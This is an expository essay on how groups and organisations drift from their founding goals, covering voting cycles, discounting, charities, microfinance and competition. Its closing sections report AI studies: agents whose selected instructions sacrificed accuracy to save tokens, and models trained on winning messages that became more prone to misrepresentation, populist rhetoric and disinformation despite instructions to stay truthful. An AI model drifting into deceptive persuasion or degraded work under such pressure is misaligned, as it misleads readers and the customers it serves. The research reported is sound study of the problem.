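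Suppose three trustees must decide how much a charity will give away this year and in each of the next two. All three want to give as much as possible, and they differ only in patience. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of something for each year of waiting. The first trustee's factor is 0, so only this year's grants count. The second's is 0.5, so next year's grants count for half and the following year's for a quarter. The third's is 1, so every year counts equally. The three plans below, in thousands of dollars, follow an example that *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) uses to show how such people vote.

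| Plan | Grants in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to first trustee | Value to second trustee | Value to third trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| Late | 110, 40, 160 | 110 | 170 | 310 |
| Early | 120, 40, 130 | 120 | 172.5 | 290 |

The first and second trustees prefer Early to Late, the first and third prefer Late to Even, and the second and third prefer Even to Early. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

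If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins. Late beats Even but then loses to Early; Early beats Late but then loses to Even; and Even beats Early but then loses to Late. Whoever draws up the agenda can therefore choose the charity's policy. If a new secretary lists the plans in a different order, the charity may go from spending early to saving for later, and a donor reading the accounts could easily conclude that the trustees had become more patient.

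Trustees who anticipate the second vote may vote differently in the first. When Even faces Late in the first vote, the third trustee can foresee that Late would then lose to Early, the plan they like least. They do better to vote for Even, which then beats Early. This changes the winner, but the secretary can still decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, because each of the three orders produces a different winner even if all three trustees think ahead.

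The cycle is possible because the least and most patient trustees can together outvote the one in the middle. This could not happen if the plans covered only two years, because any change that suited both of them would also suit the middle trustee. With a third year, the board can take money from the second year, add a little of it to the first and add a larger sum to the last. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over all possible spending plans produces cycles whenever three or more members value each year's spending in the same way and no majority of them share a discount factor. Richard McKelvey had shown in 1976 that, when policies differ in more than one respect, a series of honest majority votes can usually lead a group from any policy to any other.

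The charity will spend according to one plan for three years and perhaps another for the next three. If the plan changes, a description of the charity's operative goal based on the first period will fail in the second. One could object that the goal has not changed, because the board never had a settled preference among the three plans. That is a fair description of the board, but the charity's spending would still have changed.

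A board can escape the cycle by considering only plans that spend the same amount every year. The trustees can then compare plans on a single scale, and the middle trustee's preferred plan wins, but the board has to ignore every plan that varies from year to year. It could also adopt a rule that the current policy always enters the voting last. When trustees vote honestly, this protects the current policy in any cycle of three, whether or not the policy is a good one, but it may not when they think ahead. If Even is the current policy, the first trustee can support Late over Early in the first vote, knowing that only Late can beat Even.

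### Patience

A group of two cannot have a Condorcet cycle, but it can reverse its own plans. Suppose two people have an equal say over a fund, and one discounts each year by a factor of 0.5 and the other by 0.9. In year 0, they can arrange for the fund to receive either $10,000 in year 10 or $12,500 in year 11. They choose by averaging what each option is worth to them. An amount x that arrives t years from now is worth

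½ × 0.5ᵗ × x + ½ × 0.9ᵗ × x

| | $10,000 in year 10 | $12,500 in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value in year 0 | $1,750 | $1,960 |
| Value in year 10 | $10,000 | $8,750 |

In year 0 the pair plan to wait for the larger sum, but if they can reconsider in year 10, they take the smaller one. Neither person's preferences have changed. The impatient member would always rather have the $10,000, since to that member $12,500 a year later is worth only $6,250, and the patient member would always rather wait. But in year 0 both payments are so distant that the impatient member hardly cares about either, so the patient member in effect decides for both. By year 10 the money is close, and the impatient member cares enough to change the pair's choice.

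Using a single discount factor for the group would prevent the reversal, but if that factor is the average of the members' factors, the group can choose a plan that every member likes less than another available plan. Suppose the charity's second trustee resigned, leaving two trustees with factors of 0 and 1. Both prefer Late to Even. A charity that used their average factor, 0.5, would value the plans as the second trustee did and choose Even.

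Jackson and Yariv's theorem, which they published in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), extends this to every way of combining the members' preferences into one. It assumes that the members share a single stream of consumption over several periods. Each member has a fixed discount factor between 0 and 1 and values each period's consumption by a smooth function that rises with the amount. The group ranks streams by a smooth function of its own, which must meet two conditions:

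- Unanimity: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later, and it does not depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

Any such group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If all the members have different discount factors, that member is a dictator, meaning that the group ranks every pair of streams as that member does. A group that respects unanimity and takes account of at least two people with different discount factors must therefore violate the time-consistency condition.

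The theorem does not imply that reversals are common. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the two people in the example reverse their plan whenever the payment in year 11 is between about $11,120 and $14,290. With factors of 0.9 and 0.95, they would reverse it only if the payment were between about $10,730 and $10,810. When members differ only slightly in patience, the group reverses its plan only if it was nearly indifferent between the options.

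In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked participants to choose payments for other people who had been assigned different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, meaning they were less willing to wait when the earlier payment was immediate than when both payments were further off. Fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

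Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that nobody in the experiment came back to reconsider a plan. A participant might choose 105 tokens now over 160 in the next period, but choose the 160 when both payments were delayed by one period. Those choices show how the participant currently weighs payments at different times, but testing whether they would overturn a plan requires asking them again after the first period has passed.

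They make a similar objection to the theorem. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency requires the group to judge the future in the same way every year. In ordinary speech, a consistent group is one that sticks to its plans, and a group of people with different discount factors can do that if it lets their weights change. Each member's weight has to shrink every year in proportion to their own discount factor:

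weight in year t ∝ weight in year 0 × (discount factor)ᵗ

The two people who run the fund start with equal weights. After ten years, the patient member's weight is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times the other's. With those weights, waiting is worth about $11,240 in year 10, so they keep to the plan. But the impatient member now has less than 0.3 per cent of the total weight. Millner and Heal prove that if a group adds up its members' weighted values, and at least two members with non-zero weight have different discount factors, the group can keep its plans or its weights, but not both.

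It is not obvious whether a group should keep its original bargain or weight its members equally afresh. Millner and Heal describe twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved hers. A planner who now gave the twins equal weight would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which Millner and Heal think most people would find unfair. So when the same people stay together, it seems reasonable to hold them to the original bargain. Millner and Heal also cite a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues in which many households' spending fitted a model with shifting weights of this kind.

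For a country deciding how fast to extract its oil, Millner and Heal expect the opposite, because each generation makes its own decision and its impatient members have not yet had their share. A charity with a changing board is probably closer to this case. Each new board is likely to give its own impatient members a full say, so the charity could keep spending on present needs instead of saving for a distant purpose.

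The same difficulty arises for an AI system that serves several people or pursues several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, while playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The same calculation applies tomorrow, so it plays again and ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

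Pitis's remedy is to have the agent track how much weight each objective has left. After one day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Starting work is then worth 2.70, against 2.68 for another day of play, so the agent starts work. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

A human group could bind itself to its first plan by contract, with much the same effect. But the members' preferences in the first year would then govern every later year, and Pitis doubts that anyone should have to carry out the preferences of their ancestors. He suggests a compromise in which the old weights gradually fade and the current members' wishes replace them. A group can also avoid the problem by admitting only equally patient people and averaging their values, or by following one member and ignoring the rest. The twins could instead divide the money and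 spend it separately. That works for an inheritance, but not for a hospital that two people want to run together.

### Beliefs

Members who are equally patient may still disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties with different goals and beliefs about the world, such as two countries or a married couple, who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch asks what instructions they should agree on if they want an efficient policy, meaning one where no change would make either party better off by its own estimate without making the other worse off by the other's estimate.

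Critch proves that such a policy must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and must keep adjusting how much weight each party gets. Whenever the machine observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation. Statisticians update their confidence in rival theories the same way, except that here the party that forecasts better gets more of what it wants.

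Suppose two towns set up a joint relief agency, and each wants it to look after its own residents. The first town thinks each day of the season has a 0.8 chance of rain, and the second thinks the chance is 0.4. They start with equal weights. After three rainy days, the first town's weight has been multiplied by 0.8³, or 0.512, and the second's by 0.4³, or 0.064, so the first town counts eight times as much. A dry day would then reduce the ratio to about 2.7 to 1. But after a month with 24 rainy days and 6 dry ones, it would be about 23,000 to 1. The agency would be working almost entirely for the first town, although both towns want the same things as before.

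The second town might agree to this because it expects the weather to favour it. Critch illustrates the point with Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. A robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed weights could not carry out this bet, and whatever it did instead, at least one of them would expect to do worse.

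But at least one of them must be wrong about the colour. If red and green are equally likely, each will get 15 on average from the bet, less than they would have got by sharing. They like the arrangement only because they are both overconfident. Pitis makes a related point about a later version of Critch's proposal. If the machine has better information than the people it serves, settling their bets can leave them worse off overall, so it would be better to reconcile their beliefs first.

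Critch's result depends on the parties knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing. This is a demanding assumption, because a town that learned how confident its neighbour was about rain might well revise its own forecast. If the two towns came to agree on the chance of rain, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Critch also leaves open how to stop parties from misreporting their beliefs and how to ensure that each does at least as well as it would alone, so the second town might reasonably stop paying for the agency long before the ratio reached 23,000 to 1.

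Groups can give more power to good forecasters without any such agreement. If a bank promotes the managers who predicted a crash, it also gives them more influence over what the bank does next. If those managers also happened to care most about lending to small firms, the bank would lend more to small firms. Its priorities would have changed even though nobody had changed their mind about what a bank is for. The bank could avoid this by paying good forecasters a bonus instead of promoting them, but it would then leave decisions with people whose forecasts had been worse.

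### Admission

In the fourth case, a group changes direction because its members vote to admit new members. Suppose an association of aid workers can set its policy anywhere on a scale from 0 (working only at home) to 5 (working only abroad). Its five founders' preferred policies are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under majority voting, the median founder's preference wins, so the policy is 2.

| Members' ideal points | Policy |
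|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 |

The association first admits two people whose ideal point is 4, which moves the policy to 3. It then admits two whose ideal point is 5, which moves the policy to 4. All five founders are still members and want the same things as before, but the association now does most of its work abroad instead of at home.

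The founders might vote for this if the newcomers bring money. Suppose each pair's subscriptions are worth 1.5 a year to every existing member, and members lose the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal point. When the first pair is admitted, the founder at 2 loses 1 from the policy change and gains 1.5 from the subscriptions, a net gain of 0.5. The founders at 3 and 4 want the policy to move anyway, so these three outvote the other two. The founder at 3 now has the deciding vote. When the second pair applies, this founder also stands to lose 1 and gain 1.5, and votes yes. After both admissions, the founder at 2 has lost 4 and gained 3, and would have been better off if the association had never admitted anyone.

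A founder at 2 who thinks ahead can anticipate this. If the second pair is likely to join a year after the first, this founder can expect admitting the first pair to leave them 0.5 better off for one year and 1 worse off in every year after that. With a discount factor above one-third, they would vote with the founders at 0 and 1 to keep the first pair out. The association would then stay at five members, although its deciding voter would have accepted seven if membership could be fixed at that number.

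Kevin Roberts analysed this kind of problem in a 1999 paper. In the 2015 version, *Dynamic voting in clubs*, he assumes that people join in a fixed order of seniority, that everyone wants to belong, and that later joiners are keener on a large club than earlier ones. Members look ahead and vote on the club's size in every period. Roberts proves that the outcome is the same as if the current median member decided alone. The membership either only grows or only shrinks until it settles.

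Roberts shows that a club can stay at a size its median member would like to change. This happens when any change would give the deciding vote to someone who would take the club further than the current median member wants. The same reasoning can protect junior members of a partnership that shares a fixed profit. In a firm of nine partners ranked by seniority, the fifth has the deciding vote and would earn more if the four below left. But the third partner would then have the deciding vote and would prefer an even smaller firm, and the fifth, now the most junior, could be the next to go. The fifth partner may therefore choose to keep the four junior partners.

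In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a more general theory that covers any situation where today's decision affects who will have power tomorrow. They find that an arrangement can last because the alternatives that many members prefer would not last, and that people often resist beneficial changes because they fear what would follow. A group may therefore refuse to admit outsiders or reform its rules for reasons that have little to do with attachment to its original purpose.

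This protection requires members to foresee later votes and to care enough about the future, and Roberts points out that an unexpected shock can overcome it. If the subscriptions from each pair rose to 2.5, the founder at 2 would gain 5 and lose 4 by admitting all four newcomers, so would let them in. If subscriptions later fell, the association would not return to its old policy, because a member whose ideal point is 4 would now hold the deciding vote. A temporary shortage of money could have a similar effect by making the same subscriptions more valuable to the founders.

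Closing the membership would prevent the slide, but the association would lose the newcomers' money, and it would eventually have to replace founders who retired or died. It could instead admit the newcomers as non-voting members. The founder at 2 would then get 3 a year from the two pairs while the policy stayed at 2. Roberts thinks existing members will tend to favour this if they don't charge for membership, though he adds that voting newcomers could sometimes improve a club's decisions. The arrangement also needs people willing to pay for an association whose policy they can't vote on, and those who most want it to work abroad have the least reason to join on those terms.

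## Do organisations lose their founding purpose as they grow and age?

Voting rules can move a group away from its original policy, but the classic studies of goal drift describe changes caused by everyday administration. They identify growth as the danger, because a growing organisation needs officials, rules and allies, and may end up serving them instead of its founders' purpose. Later sociologists also studied growth and concluded that organisations find it very hard to change.

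### Officials with a living to protect

The sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the party as the first socialist party with a million members. It preached revolution and claimed to run itself democratically. In 1911, Michels argued that a small group of officials controlled the party and had come to care more about it than about the revolution.

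In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book, Michels argues that large organisations choose delegates because ten thousand members cannot meet regularly to settle their affairs. At first, members keep these delegates under tight control. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths vote to elect a chief, who needed a document signed by every member before negotiating with employers. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot. But the work came to require legal knowledge and skill at public speaking, so unions and parties began to train specialists and pay them salaries. Ordinary members could no longer follow what these specialists did.

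Much of Michels's evidence concerns how officials got their posts and kept them. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train officials. Of 141 students, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual work. In some districts the leaders nominated one another in rotation as delegates to party congresses, and the members rarely objected.

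Salaries gave the officials who held this control a reason to put the party's survival ahead of its original goal. An official who lost a post might have to return to the factory, so anything that endangered the party, including a revolution, also endangered the official's living. Michels concluded that the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself" (quoted in Drochon, *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*). He used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their principles seemed to require them to.

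In a letter of December 1910, Michels's mentor, Max Weber, doubted that the interests of leaders and members had to conflict, and pointed out that people in power are sometimes revolutionary. Drochon adds that the German party's shift from revolution to better living conditions matched what its members wanted. If so, revolution may have been only the party's stated goal, and its operative goal may have suited the members. Michels had also campaigned mainly around Marburg, where craftsmen, not factory workers, dominated a small local branch. His evidence is therefore better on who ran the party than on whether its goal had changed.

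Large organisations do not always end up under a fixed set of leaders either. In the 1950s, two rival parties regularly competed for office in the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union.

### Rules and allies

Officials can lose sight of a purpose even when they do not want to hold on to power. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that organisations need their staff to act predictably, so they train and reward people for following rules. Staff whose promotion and pension depend on a clean record then have more to fear from breaking a rule than from a bad result. Eventually they follow the rule even where it defeats its purpose.

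Merton's best-known example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had been in Antarctica, serving on an American expedition. The residence rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the country, which Balchen had shown through that service. Merton's paper is an essay that uses examples to explain how rules can become ends in themselves, but it does not measure how often they do.

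Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) draws on fieldwork to study the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 that built dams, sold electricity and promoted better farming in a poor part of the American South. Powerful local interests could have blocked the agency, so it promised to work through local institutions and handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this strategy co-optation, which means bringing outsiders who might threaten an organisation into its decision-making. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) still builds on the concept.

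Selznick observed that the new partners changed what the agency did. Its farm programme favoured prosperous farmers, and its agricultural staff opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil. The agency also largely gave up an early plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. It had let in people who wanted something different, much like the association whose founders admitted newcomers for their subscriptions. But the concessions on farming probably helped to protect the electricity programme, which the agency's leaders cared about more, so drift in one part of an organisation may help another part keep its original purpose.

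### Goals that are hard to measure

The Authority's talk of democracy at the grass roots was vague enough to cover almost any local partner. *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) links displacement to vague goals like this. Suppose a youth club exists to build character. That purpose gives its staff little idea of what to do and no way to tell whether it worked. They still have to plan their week and report to donors, so they count what they can, such as members, meetings and money. If they judge the club by attendance, they will tend to choose the activities that draw the most people, and a games room may gradually replace the evening classes.

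A measurable goal gives more protection against drift, because people can see when an organisation is neglecting it. But the organisation may also reach that goal, and then it has to find another purpose or close.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis faced this choice. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers raised money for it through its March of Dimes campaign. According to PBS, by 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health. An effective vaccine followed in 1955. The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers for a 1957 book, and Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* says the foundation then faced the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have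 done their job.

In 1958, a year after Sills's book, the foundation turned to other causes, which EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins* lists as birth defects, premature births and infant mortality. Its president, Basil O'Connor, explained the plans to local leaders. A column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960) describes its first study centre for birth defects, in Columbus, Ohio, and notes that the foundation still had polio patients to look after. The foundation now works for the health of mothers and babies.

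This is the standard example of goal succession. The leaders announced the change openly, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. But O'Connor also presented the foundation as a flexible force that could take on new health problems as they arose. This suggests that the leaders had the motive Michels described: they wanted to keep the organisation and were looking for a new purpose for it. The alternative, however, was to break up one of the country's most successful fund-raising networks while other diseases were short of money.

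### Why an organisation might stay the same

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that organisations often keep features from the period when they were founded. American industries that took shape before the age of factories, for example, still relied more on family labour in 1950 than industries that arose later. Later sociologists called this imprinting. Stinchcombe suggested that an old form might last because it still worked best, because people had interests or beliefs that depended on it, or because the organisation had no rivals to force a change.

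In 1984, Michael Hannan and John Freeman built a theory of structural inertia on similar observations. Customers and investors want an organisation to deliver the same quality every time and to be able to account for what it did. This requires settled routines, which make the organisation hard to change. Organisations without such routines tend to fail, so most of those that survive are slow to change, especially if they are large and old. Hannan and Freeman thought that an organisation that changed a core feature, such as its stated goals or the kinds of customers it serves, would be more likely to fail for a while, because it would have to learn new routines as a new organisation does.

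The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies looked for such effects in nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Diane Burton and Hannan asked how the founders had first planned to hire and manage people. Some founders wanted staff to feel like a family, some recruited stars, and others relied on formal rules. These plans still made a difference years later. For example, firms that started with a family-like culture later employed fewer managers than those that started with formal rules. Firms that switched from one approach to another lost more staff and were more likely to fail, though some may have switched because they were already in trouble. The study also looked at how firms treated employees, which is different from the purpose of the firms.

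The evidence for persistence is therefore mostly about structures and stated goals, while the evidence for drift is about operative goals, so persistence and drift can both occur in the same organisation. In Michels's account, the German party kept its programme, its hierarchy and often its leaders for decades, partly because it had begun to put its own survival first. Inertia can also stop an organisation from serving its purpose when circumstances change. If the polio foundation had kept doing what it did in 1950, it would have raised large sums to fight a disease that was disappearing.

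### Small loans to poor people

Researchers can measure whether lenders drift from their purpose in microfinance, where lenders make very small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. A small loan takes almost as much work as a large one. If arranging a loan costs $20, the lender must charge 20 per cent to recover that cost on a loan of $100, but only 2 per cent on a loan of $1,000. Lenders who need to make money therefore have a reason to look for better-off borrowers. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, has warned that such borrowers crowd out the poor in any credit scheme.

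The most notorious case is Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that grew out of a charity and sold shares to the public in 2007. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, write that a handful of people made $450 million from the sale, though the charity was also a shareholder. The sale showed how profitable lending to poor people could be, but it isn't evidence that Compartamos had stopped lending to them. Many of its critics objected more to the interest it charged.

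Mersland and Strøm collected data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan, adjusted for local prices, was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period. This suggests that lenders were not moving to richer customers, who tend to take larger loans. Lenders also made more loans to groups and in rural areas, which usually means reaching poorer people. Only their preference for lending to women weakened.

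But the study also supports part of Yunus's worry. Lenders with higher profits per customer tended to make larger loans, and so did those with higher costs. The effect of costs was about one and a half times as large. Mersland and Strøm conclude that pursuing profit pushes lenders towards richer customers, but that cutting costs can offset this.

A flat average for the industry can hide drift in its members. Suppose ten lenders raise their average loan from $400 to $500 while ten new ones open with an average of $250. If all twenty have the same number of customers, the industry's average falls to $375, though every original lender has moved towards larger loans. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that lenders with smaller loans may have joined their dataset late. Older lenders did not make larger loans on average, but in one regression that controlled for costs and profits, a lender's loans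 grew as it aged. Most lenders supplied only about four years of figures, a short time for a founding purpose to be lost. The lenders had also asked to be rated, usually to attract outside money, so they may not have been typical.

Loan size is a rough guide to customers' poverty. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains that lenders start new customers on small loans and offer more once they have repaid. Mersland and Strøm's lenders were gaining customers at 44 per cent a year, and at that rate about 31 per cent of customers are new. If first loans are $200 and later ones $400, the average loan is about $339. When growth stops, the average rises to $400 even if the lender serves the same kind of people. Rapid growth could also hide real drift, because small first loans to many new customers would pull the average down while the lender was moving to richer ones.

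Another study, *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), covered 600 lenders in 84 countries and did find signs of drift among those that were rapidly becoming more commercial. Their average loans grew as the mix of customers changed. This is compatible with Mersland and Strøm's result if drift occurs mainly in that group and other lenders offset it. Yet Mersland and Strøm also cite a 2004 analysis which found that 39 charities had kept sight of their mission after becoming regulated lenders. Researchers were still divided after 2010. They could make progress by recording how poor new customers are before and after a lender begins to work for profit.

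### When drift is adaptation

Even good data on customers would not settle what a change meant. A lender that began to serve shopkeepers might be abandoning the poor, or it might be earning the money to reach more of them. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) argued that management scholars had been too quick to treat mission drift as a failure. It defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they believe it is. In its theory, outsiders judge separately whether the organisation is being true to itself and whether it is responding to a changing world.

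A change looks more authentic if leaders seem to have planned it. Google set out to organise the world's information and then went into robotics and biotechnology, but observers mostly saw this as a deliberate extension of the company. At General Motors, by contrast, managers of separate brands changed their ranges without much coordination, until some Chevrolets cost more than Cadillacs and customers no longer knew what each brand stood for.

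A change looks more responsive if it affects the core of the business. Netflix moved from distributing other people's films to making its own programmes. The video-rental chain Blockbuster partnered with technology companies but left its main business unchanged, and did not rent DVDs online until 2004.

Grimes and colleagues also expect drift to be more likely when an organisation has too little money or plenty of it than when it has just enough. An organisation short of money has to please whoever can provide it, and one with plenty can afford to experiment, so either may change its core business. America Online, for instance, used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. The prediction qualifies the coalition view, on which spare resources keep a firm's goals steady by letting it avoid hard choices. A moderate reserve might do that, but a very large one tempts leaders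 to try something new.

Grimes and colleagues illustrate the theory behind these predictions with examples but do not test it. Calling Netflix responsive is easy in hindsight, now that Blockbuster has collapsed. Their definition of drift also depends on what outsiders notice, so a charity that quietly spent less on its cause would not count as drifting until somebody found out. If drift means a change of goal that nobody decided on, Google's expansion is not drift. *Anchors Aweigh?*, a published reply by Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, argues that scholars need a theory of what a mission is before they can have a theory of drift.

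Most of the successful examples are companies that found new ways to make money, which their owners presumably wanted from the start. A charity is different because the people it serves are usually not the people who pay for it. Grimes (2019), writing for investors, calls the idea that new directions must harm an organisation "a lazy and often false assumption". An investor in a microfinance lender could profit greatly if the lender moved to richer customers, but the poor borrowers it stopped serving would not benefit.

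### A fair sample

Famous cases can make loss of purpose look more common than it is, because striking changes attract attention. OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure made headlines, whereas a food bank that hands out food for forty years does not. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 charities lose their purpose, and that researchers or journalists write about 25 of them and about 10 of the 950 that keep theirs. Then 25 of the 35 published cases, or 71 per cent, describe a lost purpose, although only 5 per cent of the charities lost one. Published cases of succession instead tend to leave out organisations that achieved their goal and closed. If the polio foundation had closed in 1956, it would have been a complete success, but few sociologists would have had a reason to discuss it.

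A better study would choose organisations when they were founded, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would write down each one's purpose narrowly enough that its spending could contradict it, then track the share of spending that went on that purpose, including in organisations that later merged or closed. American charities already describe their missions and report the cost of their largest programmes in annual tax returns. Researchers would need to compare spending with the original statement because organisations revise their missions. Facebook, for example, announced a new one after public criticism. In a review, Aguilera, De Massis and colleagues (2023) propose that scholars treat performance as the achievement of goals, which the same records could help them measure.

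Such data would help decide between the theories. If Michels is right, the share spent on the founding purpose should fall as the number of paid officials grows. If Hannan and Freeman are right, large, old organisations should seldom change whom they serve, and those that do should often fail soon afterwards. If Grimes and colleagues are right, big changes should be most common among the poorest and the richest organisations. Researchers would also need minutes of meetings to tell deliberate changes from drift. They would need figures on need as well, because a polio charity ought to spend less on polio once a vaccine is available.

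Warner and Havens's idea would be the hardest to test, since almost any pattern of spending would fit the vaguest purposes. But if staff with vague goals do fall back on counting members and money, their organisations should spend a growing share of their income on recruitment and fund-raising. Researchers could measure that share without deciding what counts as building character.

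## Does competition wear away every goal except success?

A charity's own officials or rules can displace its purpose even if it has no rivals. Competition can also wear a purpose away in two ways, which the Price equation separates. Competition might make people and firms behave worse, or the scrupulous ones might disappear while the others grow.

### How people behave when they compete

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested the first possibility by having 45 research teams each design an online experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version. The organisers randomly divided 18,123 participants among the experiments. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version they also earned 70p for claiming more than a randomly chosen rival,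 so lying paid better. In another experiment, participants moved sliders, and the competitive version offered £10 to whoever did most in a group of 25. They then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

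The effect of competition varied widely between designs. Four experiments showed clear evidence of harm and one showed clear evidence of improvement. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could affect a participant's chance of winning. The effect in these designs did not differ clearly from the effect in the other 19, but the study had limited power to detect a difference.

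The participants were strangers who competed briefly for small sums, so the results are only a rough guide to how managers behave when their jobs are at stake. Nobody went out of business, so the experiments could not show what happens when competitors who behave in certain ways replace those who don't.

### Selection among instructions

Pilgrim and colleagues built their market to study replacement in isolation. Its 20 agents all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

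One version of the market fined agents 500 units for an error. Another had no fines but charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and gave it a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version without payments, they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

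| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

Where errors cost money, an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. At the starting accuracy, a typical agent lost 215 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. Where tokens cost money, a typical agent lost 209 units a round at first, and answering correctly did not reduce the loss.

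The token charge lowered accuracy indirectly, because a language model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Instructions that survived the token charge included "You are a silent calculator", while those that survived the fines included "Double-check your calculations".

None of the agents could have planned this, because they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the instructions did not know the rule either. The market with the token charge behaved as if brevity were its goal, much as Alchian's surviving firms seem to pursue profit.

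The neutral version helps separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting. Accuracy seemed to rise in that version too, although the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. Rewriting may therefore explain part of the rise to 94 per cent, but it cannot easily explain the fall to 10 per cent, because that change was in the opposite direction.

Competition thus improved the arithmetic service in one market and ruined it in the other. The harm depended on that market paying for wrong answers, which customers who checked the answers would refuse to do. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that customers cannot check some kinds of work, and often don't check even when they can.

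### Training on whatever wins

Developers can also change a model directly by training it on its most successful work. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They told the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers commented on them and chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and the readers' comments.

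A separate language model checked the messages for harm before and after training. It agreed with human checkers on 88 of 100 examples.

| Type of harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% and 1.27% | 2.28% and 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% and 29.87% | 23.02% and 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% and 7.23% | 5.08% and 6.41% |
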